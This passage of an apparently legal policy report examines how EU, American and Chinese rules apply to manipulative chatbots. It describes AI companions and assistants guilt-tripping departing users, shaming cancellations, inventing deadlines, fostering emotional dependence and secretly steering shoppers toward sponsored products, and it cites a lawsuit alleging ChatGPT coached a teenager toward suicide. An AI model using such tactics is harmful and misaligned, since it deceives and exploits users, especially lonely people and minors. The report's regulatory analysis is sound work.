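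Article 25 also excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or by the GDPR. The more clearly a chatbot conversation aims at a sale, the more clearly the directive covers it, and the less likely Article 25 is to apply. If a chatbot on a marketplace invents a deadline, an authority would have to use the directive, even though the marketplace is a platform and the chatbot is manipulating its users.

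### Where ChatGPT fits

The Commission designated ChatGPT for stricter supervision under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The act reserves this supervision for very large online platforms and very large online search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The distinction matters because Article 25 applies to platforms but not to search engines.

ChatGPT fits the definition of a search engine much better than that of an online platform. Under the act, a search engine lets people enter a query on any subject, searches in principle all websites, and returns results in any format. ChatGPT does roughly this when it looks something up. OpenAI's published count of European users, about 120 million a month in 2025, was for ChatGPT's search feature. It is hard to describe ChatGPT as spreading its users' information to the public, as an online platform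 does, because a conversation is private unless the user shares it. As a search engine, ChatGPT would be outside Article 25, however manipulative its answers were.

Article 25 might still cover the part of the service that lets people publish customised versions of ChatGPT for others to use, which looks more like what a platform does. If that is more than a minor side feature, the article would apply to it with or without a designation, because the article binds ordinary platforms as well as very large ones.

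Designation in either category also brings duties relevant to manipulation. Four months after the Commission notifies the company, around the end of 2026, OpenAI must assess the risks from the design and functioning of the designated service and reduce those it finds. The risks include serious harm to people's mental wellbeing, and the preamble mentions interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions". This duty is less direct than a ban. OpenAI could breach it by ignoring evidence that its chatbot makes lonely people dependent, but a single guilt-inducing reply would not be a breach. If the Commission treats only ChatGPT's web searches as the search engine, the duty may not cover ChatGPT's more personal conversations.

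### Whether a generated sentence is part of an interface

There is a good textual argument that what a chatbot says is part of its interface. A language model is software that produces sentences, and without them a chatbot's interface is just a text box and a send button. Article 25 also covers how a company "operates" its interface, so a regulator would not have to show that anybody designed a particular sentence. The preamble refers to the "functionalities" of an interface, and replying is a chatbot's main function.

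Regulators already treat fixed wording as part of a design. The Commission's decision against X relied partly on the sentence "This account is verified", and Amazon's settlement bans a label on a button. It would be strange if a forbidden label became lawful when the same words appeared in a chat message.

On the opposite reading, the interface is what surrounds the chatbot's words, and the words themselves are content. The Digital Services Act gives this reading some support because it refers to advertisements that platforms present "on their online interfaces", as if the two were separate. This reading also keeps a rule about dark patterns from becoming a rule about everything a chatbot writes. If every sentence were part of the interface, misleading a user by giving the wrong date for a battle would start to look like deceptive design. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, Judge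 Conway similarly separated defects in the app's design from the ideas and expressions in it, although she was applying American product-liability law.

The distinction between interface and content comes from services where other people supply the content. X, for example, builds the page and its users write the posts. ChatGPT's replies have no outside author. User-made companion characters are a mixed case, since the creator describes the personality but the company's model writes every reply.

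A more sensible test would be whether the behaviour is a stable property of the product. In the Harvard audit of companion apps, PolyBuzz tried to keep users from leaving after 59% of their goodbyes and Flourish never did. A difference that large is as much a feature of the two products as the position of a cancel button. "Design" and "operate" would then cover recurring pressure but not an isolated reply, such as one that gives the wrong date for the battle. No statute sets out such a test, and a regulator would need to examine many conversations to apply it.

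### A chatbot that makes a departing user feel guilty

Suppose a user of an AI companion called Luna types "goodnight", and Luna replies, "So you're just going to leave me here alone?" The user can close the app at any time. The table compares this exchange with three variations. The classifications are this report's own.

| What happens | If generated words are part of the interface | If the interface is only the frame |
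|---|---|---|
| Luna pleads, but the close button works | The interface is manipulative | Nothing is wrong with the interface |
| A subscriber can cancel only by talking to Luna, who pleads | The pleading and the lack of a button both count | Only the lack of a button counts |
| The app sends a notification an hour later: "I can't stop crying" | The notification and its wording both count | The unwanted notification may count, but probably not its wording |
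| The exit button is labelled "Abandon Luna" | The label counts | The label counts, because the company fixed it |

The two readings differ most in the simplest case, where the manipulation is entirely in the chatbot's words. They differ less in the cancellation case, because the subscriber has to cancel through a conversation instead of a button. Even a judge who prefers the narrow reading might accept that Luna's replies are part of the cancellation process, since a subscriber must get through them to cancel.

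Even if the broad reading prevailed, little would change under the present laws. California's definition would not apply to any of the four cases, since none involves a privacy choice. Article 25 would apply only if the app were a platform and its maker were not a small company. If Luna pleaded with a paying subscriber who was trying to cancel, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive would cover the conduct, so Article 25 would not. An EU authority would then have to rely on the directive's rules on aggressive practices, which do not mention interfaces, but violations of them are harder to prove.

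### What the proposal would replace

The Digital Fairness Act would repeal the directive and reissue its rules as a regulation, which applies in every member state without each having to pass its own version. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the existing blacklist would carry over. An authority could therefore still rely on those rules if it failed to convince a court that Luna's words are part of an interface.

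There are also new rules on digital practices. The central one, Article 10, forbids traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers", as quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Much of Article 10 is copied from Article 25, but it would bind every trader with an online interface, including shops, subscription services and the makers of AI companions. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that a trader outside Europe would have to comply if it targeted EU consumers.

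Small changes in the wording could matter a lot. "Likely to" means an authority would not have to show that the interface had manipulated anyone. But Article 10 refers to economic behaviour, while Article 25 protects free and informed decisions in general. The word "otherwise" is ambiguous. It may mean that manipulation is unlawful in itself, in which case an authority could avoid much of the proof that the *Compass Banca* judgment requires. Or it may mean that manipulation is one way of distorting economic behaviour, and that the authority must show a likely distortion in every case.

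A breach of any of the new digital rules would automatically be an unfair practice, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. An authority therefore would not have to show separately that the trader fell below the standard of professional diligence.

The proposal leaves unclear what counts as a chatbot's interface. In a policy brief from May 2026, DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, had proposed widening the definition of a commercial practice to include "all influences, designs, and interactions" that people encounter online, which would cover conversations. Article 10 instead uses the narrower terms of the Digital Services Act.

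Read literally, the proposal and the Digital Services Act would also each defer to the other over a manipulative chatbot on a platform. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments by German researchers, says that the proposal gives way where the two acts overlap. But Article 25 of the Digital Services Act does not apply to practices covered by the old directive, and the Commission explains in its memorandum that references to the directive would become references to the new regulation. A court would presumably resolve the conflict, but Parliament and the Council could more easily fix the text.

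### The ten banned designs

Article 10 refers to a new part of the blacklist containing ten deceptive designs that would always be unlawful. The whole list has 62 items, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), which reported on a draft leaked two days before publication, mentioned fake notifications. The table lists seven designs that journalists and campaigners have singled out, and whether a chatbot could use each one with words alone.

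| Banned design | Could a chatbot do it in words? |
|---|---|
| Creating a false impression of scarcity | Yes, by writing "only two left" |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | Yes, this is close to confirmshaming |
| Repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision | Yes, by renewing an offer after a refusal |
| Deliberately complicating refusal | Yes, by asking more questions before it accepts a no |
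| Fake notifications | Yes, if it announces something that has not happened |
| Making the highlighted option look like the only one | Partly, by not mentioning the alternatives |
| Pre-ticked extras | No, although it could add an item to an order unasked |

Most of the seven could therefore occur in conversation. No entry on the current blacklist applied when the language app's assistant asked Meera whether she was giving up on speaking Tamil with her grandmother. The proposed entry on refusal would fill that gap. Under it, an authority could argue that the assistant presented her cancellation as the wrong choice, and would not need evidence of how the average consumer would have reacted.

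How useful these entries are against chatbots will depend on their exact wording. Stanciuc refers to "nagging pop-ups", whereas Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, describes repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. Both seem to describe the same prohibition. A chatbot can repeat an offer five times without a pop-up, so a court that treated pop-ups as the standard case might not apply the entry to it.

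The seven entries still don't cover affection, such as the assistant's fond farewell to Meera, in which it called her its favourite person to talk to. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, had asked in February for a ban on "emotionally manipulative framing" designed to pressure people or distort their decisions. Such a ban would come much closer to covering the farewell, but courts would have to decide when a warm sentence becomes manipulative. The entry on refusal is narrower and easier to check against a transcript.

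### Staying in the chat as a decision

A companion that pleads with a user of its free version is not selling anything at that moment. This would be less of an obstacle under the proposal. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) makes clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. They regard this as a clarification of how lawyers already interpret the directive, not as a new rule. But an authority would no longer have to argue the point, and the provision covers exactly the decision that Luna was trying to influence.

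Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission estimates the measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their lost time. In the Harvard experiments, manipulative farewells delayed people by an average of at most a minute and a half. Such a delay would be hard to present as a substantial injury under American law, but it is a type of harm that the Commission counts.

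The proposal would also widen the directive's special standard for vulnerable groups. The new Article 5(3) would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A widow could then qualify in the weeks after her husband's death, even if she was not otherwise vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, argues that loneliness, exhaustion or money worries can also change how people respond to commercial pressure. Ordinary loneliness would probably not be grave enough to meet the new test, even though lonely people are among the obvious customers for an AI companion.

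### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 of the proposal covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, "certain AI interactions". A company would have to let users turn off such features if it designed them to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee that effect. Foreseeability matters for chatbots because a model may acquire habits in training that nobody intended. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposal and the EU's planned KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

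Autoplay is easy to turn off, but it is less obvious how a company would turn off a chatbot's tendency to plead, flatter or end every answer with a new proposal. It could offer a setting that adds "do not ask the user to stay" to the system prompt, but the model might not always follow this instruction. It could also train a plainer version of the companion. The company would then have to decide which behaviours belonged to the feature, including whether turning off the pleading should also turn off the compliments.

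A companion chatbot might also try to talk users out of using the switch. As Sibony and colleagues summarise it, Article 29 of the proposal bans any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, "including interface design". If interface design is only one example of the prohibited conduct, an authority would not need to decide whether the chatbot's words were part of an interface, as it would under the interface rule.

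Many critics think the features should be off by default. The Commission considered this and rejected it, partly out of concern about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said many adults like such features, such as streaks in sport or language-learning apps. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that Virkkunen promised a "very visible" option. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens in Parliament, predicted a new "stupid cookie banner" and warned of a historic mistake.

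Domínguez de Olazábal makes the same comparison with cookie banners, which turned a legal protection into a series of obstacles for users. She objects that the proposal leaves users to defend themselves against practices that companies deliberately design and test. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. Those respondents are not a sample of the public, so the figure shows little about what most users would prefer.

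Her legal objection is more important for chatbots. A company might argue that it may use emotional pressure as long as it provides an off switch, although that pressure might already be unlawful under Article 10 or the general rules. She sensibly wants the text amended to make clear that a switch is no defence to manipulation. In the experiments on sponsored books, warnings and labels did little to stop a persuasive assistant from steering shoppers. A setting that users must first find and understand may do even less, especially for somebody who is fond of the companion and doesn't think of its pleading as a feature.

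ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, objects that Article 17 has no scientific basis and calls addictive design a "made-up category". It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features causing addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could include books and television.

This criticism has some force, because the evidence on chatbots described earlier does not show that they cause clinical addiction. It is also hard to say when a long evening with a companion becomes excessive, which companies will want to know before they build a switch. But the Commission can justify a switch without a medical diagnosis, since people may reasonably want to control a feature that keeps them online longer than they intended. The criticism also does not affect Article 10. When Luna pleads with a user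 who has said goodnight, an authority can assess whether the reply was manipulative without proof that the user is addicted.

### Assistants that can buy things

Articles 26 and 27 contain rules for software that can make decisions and conclude contracts for a consumer, often called AI agents. Dolejš explains that the definition does not depend on the one in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, so it may include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. The rules cover an agent even if its user approves each purchase.

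Consumers would have to choose how much freedom the agent has when they first use it. It could ask them to confirm every contract, ask only about certain kinds, such as those above a maximum price, or buy without asking. They could change the setting at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to give basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

These rules would deal well with an assistant that takes a shopper's remark "those are nice" as an order for a pair of boots, but they would do much less about one that talks her into wanting the boots. Once the assistant has stated the price and she has clearly approved the purchase, she has gone through the proper steps, whatever made her want them. The law professor Christoph Busch, whom Dolejš cites, sees the related duty to provide information as a way to prevent agents from becoming "double agents" that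 secretly serve somebody else. This concern is closer to the problem in the book experiments. However, an assistant that can recommend products but cannot conclude a contract does not seem to meet the definition, and neither does an ordinary AI companion.

Some less novel provisions might help more chatbot users. Stanciuc reports that every online subscription would need a termination button, and that consumers would keep a right to reach a human. Meera could then cancel her language course without negotiating with the assistant. Free trials could not turn into paid plans unless the customer actively accepted. But Busch points out in *Digitalregeln* that this rule covers only free trials, and he would have preferred it to include trials that cost a symbolic euro. JustAnswer's customers paid one or five dollars to join, so a similar offer in Europe could fall outside the rule.

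The proposal would do little to stop a chatbot from using what a user has confided in it earlier. Article 12 would forbid advertising based on profiling that uses specially protected data, such as information about health. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article does not include it. Meera's wish to speak with her grandmother is not specially protected data, and it is debatable whether an attempt to keep a subscriber counts as advertising.

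### Fines, dates and additions to the list

The Commission has paired the act with a second proposal, on how consumer authorities cooperate. Together, the two would let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. National fines in coordinated cases would still be based on turnover in the countries concerned. Companies based outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative there, according to *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (Kitson, 2026). This requirement would be useful against companion-app makers, many of which are American.

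Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text, and the act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers that period short for a law that would force so many companies to redesign their interfaces. *Digitalregeln* cites a timetable under which the rules would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Article 17 seems the most likely to change, because both campaigners and a think tank that opposes the rule altogether have objected to it.

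The Commission could later add designs to the new part of the blacklist, and features to Article 17, without a new law, whereas only the EU's legislature can extend the present list. If companion chatbots still sent departing users pleas to stay, the Commission could in principle name the practice and ban it much faster than a new law could. EU law limits this power by reserving the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council, and a company could argue that a new outright ban is one of them.

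Sibony and colleagues welcome the Commission's power to extend the blacklist but want it to apply to the whole list, including practices that have nothing to do with screens. They want this to protect consumers offline, but it would also help chatbot users. The draft attaches the power to the article on interfaces, so a company could challenge a ban on pleading by arguing that a chatbot's sentence is not an interface design. If the power covered the whole list, the Commission could ban pleading as sales conduct, just as the directive already bans a salesman from saying he will lose his job.

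## What do laws written for chatbots add?

Laws that regulate an AI system's behaviour directly avoid the argument over interfaces, because whatever a chatbot writes is something the system does. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulation by AI, but only where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely. Newer rules in Europe, the United States and China address emotional dependence on chatbots more directly. Most of these rules mainly protect children or cover companion apps, and they do little about a general-purpose assistant that steers adults into small purchases.

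### Manipulative techniques under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) forbids companies to supply or use an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must be meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or actually do so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An authority has to establish all these elements and a plausible causal link between them.

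The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain each element with examples, several of them about chatbots. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

Subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice, have little to do with text chat. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The guidelines' example is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out a scam. A chatbot that simply gets facts wrong may not count, particularly if the company has warned users about errors, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health.

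The European Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. They typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. The ban also covers people who notice the influence but cannot resist it, so it is broader than the philosophers' definition of manipulation as hidden influence. It could cover a user who recognizes the tactic when his AI companion sends messages begging him to stay.

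The word "purposefully" is hard to apply when manipulative behaviour emerged in training. According to the guidelines, the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. But they exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. A court might read "purposefully" more strictly, especially since the guidelines say that Article 5 should be interpreted narrowly because its fines are so high.

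### Distorted decisions and significant harm

The guidelines' test for a distorted decision borrows from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The effect need only be likely, but it must be substantial, and an authority normally considers the effect on the average member of the affected group. If the manipulation is highly personalised, the authority may instead consider its effect on a particular individual, which is a useful departure from consumer law. An authority could examine how the remark about the grandmother was likely to affect Meera, the customer cancelling her language course, without asking how an average customer would have reacted to a remark that only Meera received.

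The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. In one of the guidelines' examples, a wellbeing chatbot urges people to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies even if the provider did not intend this, as long as serious injury was reasonably likely and the provider had not taken suitable precautions. In another example, an AI companion uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, encouraging "addiction-like behaviour" and potentially suicidal behaviour.

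Most of the manipulation described so far would fall well short of this. Meera's subscription fee is not a significant loss, and neither is the short delay that a manipulative farewell caused in the Harvard experiments. The European Commission says that short-term, reversible effects may count for less unless they occur frequently, and that psychological harm can accumulate. Hundreds of manipulative farewells over a year might therefore matter if they made one person seriously dependent.

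The number of people affected is relevant, but the guidelines also say that the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". An authority apparently could not add up losses of a few euros from each of a million customers, as the FTC can when it argues that a practice is unfair. The guidelines treat dark patterns as an example of manipulative or deceptive techniques only "when they are likely to cause significant harms".

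But Article 5 protects everyone, not just consumers, and applies outside commerce. An authority could act against a free companion chatbot that drove a user towards self-harm without having to identify a purchase, a subscription or any other way the company made money from it.

### Where lawful persuasion ends

The guidelines allow persuasion to appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided it is open about the system's objectives, gives accurate information and leaves people able to make up their own minds. Advertising is not manipulative in itself. The European Commission illustrates the difference between persuasion and manipulation with two systems that read customers' emotions. One does so with their knowledge to improve customer support, while the other does so secretly to offer more expensive products when a customer is most likely to buy.

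The guidelines also say that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Who benefits is a poor test by itself, because a widow can be manipulated into buying a furnace she needs.

The assistants that secretly promoted sponsored books failed the test of openness, so their conduct was not lawful persuasion. But Article 5 would not prohibit it, because ending up with the wrong novel is not significant harm. Only consumer law and other rules can cover the wide range of conduct that is neither lawful persuasion nor banned by Article 5.

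The guidelines similarly allow a companion to have a human-like design that makes users more engaged, as long as it avoids other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. They even allow a chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort. Article 5 therefore mainly bans manipulation that causes serious harm, and a company can exploit people's weaknesses without breaking it if the consequences are mild.

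### Vulnerable people and ordinary loneliness

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Significant harm is again required, but an authority does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines explain that people in these groups already have a reduced capacity to protect themselves.

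One example is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacity of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Another is a system that simulates human emotions when interacting with children, fostering an unhealthy attachment and manipulating how long they spend with it.

Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. A companion chatbot that exploits an adult's loneliness can therefore break only the general ban in Article 5(1)(a), unless the person belongs to a protected group for another reason. This is a serious limit in a law on chatbots, since many people turn to companions because they are lonely.

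The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't help much either. The Bennett School of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge (2025) points out that they cover only biometric data, such as facial expressions, and not the conversational patterns that companion apps try to read. A companion app can infer that a user is sad from what they type without triggering those rules.

### Fines but no known manipulation case

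Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce the ban. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

No authority appears to have announced a case under either manipulation ban, although both have applied for 22 months. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the AI Act's first enforcement test, in October, concerns incidents at AI laboratories. Authorities could be investigating privately, but nobody yet knows how an authority or a court would apply the harm threshold to a real companion app.

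Students at Sciences Po's law clinic in Paris examined the existing rules with BEUC and tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) concludes that the AI Act, the GDPR and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive are promising but have limited practical use against designs that cause dependency.

Another part of Article 5 shows how a more specific ban could work. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that since 2 December this provision has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Because the ban is defined by the output and the lack of consent, an authority does not have to show that the system distorted a decision or caused significant harm. Legislators could in principle ban a particular kind of chatbot reply in the same way,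 such as one that pleads with a departing user to stay, though they would have to decide how to treat fiction and role-play.

### The EU KIDS Act and emotional dependence

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which deals explicitly with chatbot relationships. It would protect minors across social media, games, AI chatbots and other services. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said at the launch that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

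Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess a system's risks before releasing it and monitor it afterwards, although micro and small companies would be exempt from the monitoring. A social network or game with a built-in chatbot could not activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

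The authority would have much less to prove than under Article 5 of the AI Act, because it would have to show likely dependency rather than a distorted decision and significant harm. The duty would also cover gradual pressure better than a list of forbidden phrases would. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. No single message seems harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion at the expense of other people.

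It is hard to decide when attachment becomes dependency. A child can confide in a chatbot and find comfort without obvious harm, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh thinks the grey area begins when, for instance, the chatbot acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from human relationships. An authority could recognise these behaviours in transcripts. If Parliament and the Council put such examples in the text, companies would find the rule easier to follow than a general warning about dependency.

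Roeingh also objects that Article 14 does not expressly address training, even though training can make a model consistently agreeable and human-like. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the duty covers the system's behaviour. A provider whose model became too affectionate in training would still have to correct it, by retraining or other means. But a rule on training could prevent the problem earlier, for example by forbidding developers to reward a model for keeping children in conversation.

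### A chatbot that must forget

The proposal would also stop chatbots, by default, from using information or analysis from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. According to its preamble, persistent memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

This is the most direct answer so far to a chatbot's use of what someone has confided in it. If Meera were 15 and lived in the EU, the assistant could not normally bring up in June what she had said about her grandmother in March. An authority would not have to decide whether the remark was confirmshaming or whether her misfortune was grave enough.

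However, memory can protect a child. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day to a chatbot that has no record of the conversation. The proposal makes an exception where reusing the information is necessary for safety. But a provider may have to store and search many conversations to find the ones that matter for safety, so the exception could preserve much of the data collection that worries the Commission. Some products also work less well without memory. A language tutor, for example, has to identify a pupil's mistakes again in every lesson.

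The decision to include general chatbots seems right. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a survey of 970 French children and teenagers. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents of children that age put the figure at 26%. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. A law limited to apps that advertise friendship could miss many of these conversations.

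Galissaire also notes that the Commission proposed a minimum age for social media but took a different approach to chatbots. Galissaire's earlier article, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026), observes that the proposal adds to existing rules. For example, the Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to keep minors safe, but many chatbots are not platforms, so the proposal's Article 14 would fill a gap.

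Adults would benefit only indirectly, if a company made one cautious version of its chatbot for everybody. The company could instead check users' ages and keep the version that acts needier for adults. Article 14 also does not cover a chatbot that recommends a sponsor's trainers to a teenager in a neutral tone, because the recommendation does not simulate a relationship, even though it may change what the teenager buys.

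### American companion laws

American states have so far concentrated on disclosure, self-harm and children. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, associates disclosure with California's SB 243, self-harm with New York's companion law, and the protection of minors with Connecticut's SB 5. But the California and New York laws both require disclosures, as well as procedures for users who talk about suicide.

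| Law | Main protection against harmful chatbots | Who benefits | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Notice that the chatbot is AI, a suicide protocol, and extra rules for minors | All users, with more protection for minors | People injured by a violation can sue |
| New York's companion law | Regular reminders that the chatbot is AI, and a suicide protocol | All users | The state attorney general |
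| Connecticut SB 5 | Protection of minors | Mainly minors | Not a point on which Mills compares the laws |

California's private right to sue is important because injured users do not have to persuade a regulator to act. But they can sue only over violations of SB 243, which does not prohibit chatbots from flattering people or making them feel guilty. The British experiment on political persuasion suggests that telling users a chatbot is AI is also weak protection against manipulation.

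Another California bill, SB 300, goes further. Mills reports that it includes measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" and the fostering of emotional dependence. As of August 2026, it had cleared the Assembly's appropriations committee but was not yet law. Such a ban would regulate the pressure itself. Its value would depend on the definition, because "engagement techniques" could mean anything from pleading with a user to offering another recipe.

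Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills to its technology commission, JCOTS, for study in 2026, one general and one about companions and minors. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) favours rules on design features over rules on content, along with privacy-respecting defaults and reviews of how well each law works. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction between design and content in the case against Character.AI. Regulating design might make a law easier to defend against free-speech objections, but it would again raise the question of whether a chatbot's habit of pleading is a design feature or content.

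S. 4199, a U.S. Senate bill that has not become law, includes a finding that chatbots may put advertising directly into their replies or steer users towards products because of how developers trained the model. Another finding is that long conversations weaken safeguards against harmful patterns. These are two of the main problems with conversational manipulation, but the bill mainly concerns minors.

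### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates emotional dependence among adults as well as children. According to Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup*, the rules cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction and prohibit platforms from encouraging emotional dependency, addiction or excessive use. Customer-service bots and workplace assistants should fall outside the rules.

Whether these laws cover a product depends on how it behaves. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the first draft covered systems that imitate human personality, thinking and communication, whatever form the interaction took. A virtual pet would count only if it offered continuing, emotionally oriented interaction. The draft excluded companies' internal tools and products for users overseas. Under this approach, the rules might cover a general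 assistant that acted as a confidant, but probably not one that only answered tax questions.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, contrasts China's technical requirements and central oversight with the American states' reliance on liability and lawsuits. China has long limited the time minors can spend on video games, and Carnegie says it is now applying such anti-addiction methods to AI for the first time. Central oversight could let officials demand changes before anybody is badly hurt, whereas an injured Californian has to sue afterwards. But China's rules also give the state a say in which relationships adults may have with software, and the "excessive use" they ban is hard to define, as is addictive design in the EU's proposals.

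### What still falls outside

The table compares the main rules by the people, products and conduct they cover. Several entries are matters of interpretation, because no court has ruled on those points.

| Rule | Adults | General assistants | Commercial steering | Single replies or long-run patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Yes | Yes | If significant harm is likely | Both, but one reply will rarely do enough harm |
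| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Only in the protected groups | Yes | If significant harm is likely | Both, with the same difficulty |
| KIDS Act proposal, Article 14 | No | Yes, if minors can access them | Only through simulated relationships | Mainly patterns |
| California SB 243 and New York's law | Yes | Arguably, if they sustain a relationship | No | Neither, apart from replies about self-harm and similar dangers |
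| China's rules | Yes | If they offer continuous emotional interaction | Only where it encourages dependency | Mainly patterns |

Article 5(1)(a) has the widest scope and the highest threshold. The rules on dependency have a lower threshold but leave out most adults in Europe, and they are poorly suited to an assistant designed to make one sale rather than build a lasting relationship. If a shop's chatbot uses a customer's recent divorce to sell her a more expensive mattress, none of the rules in the table clearly forbids it. The off switch in the proposed Digital Fairness Act would not help her, because she is not using the chatbot compulsively. She would have to rely on ordinary consumer law, under which an authority could treat the sales pitch as an aggressive practice.

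## How would a regulator prove manipulation, and what defences would it meet?

An authority acting for the divorced mattress customer would first have to find out what the chatbot told her. Unlike a web page, which shows many customers the same design, a chatbot writes new words for each customer, and it is possible that nobody at the company wrote or read the sentence that changed her mind.

Researchers can study a social network by collecting what it shows on public profiles, as Belli (2026) notes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. But only the user and the company can see a chat, so outside auditors may have to ask users to donate their conversations. People who feel manipulated may be more likely to volunteer, so donated chats can show that a tactic exists but not how common it is.

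A regulator can also demand records from the company. The best evidence will usually be something the company produced for all its users, such as an instruction to the model or an internal experiment, along with enough conversations to show what the model did.

### What a company's records can show

Chat logs are the most direct evidence, but both sides can quote from them. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT coached a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, to kill himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company behind Meera's language app could similarly produce two years of patient, honest lessons. That would be a poor defence of the invented deadline on the half-price deal, which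 was false however good the lessons were, but the log can't show why Meera kept paying.

Training records show what the developers rewarded. If they rewarded longer conversations, the company wanted longer conversations, but it may not have expected the model to prolong them by making people feel guilty.

Experiments on user retention could be more useful. A company can give a new version of its chatbot to a random half of its users and compare how many in each half stay. If the new version pleads with departing users, more of them stay, and the company keeps that version, the experiment shows both the effect on a typical customer and what the company knew. An EU authority normally has to establish that effect when the blacklist doesn't apply. De Freitas and colleagues had to build their own companion chatbot to get comparable data.

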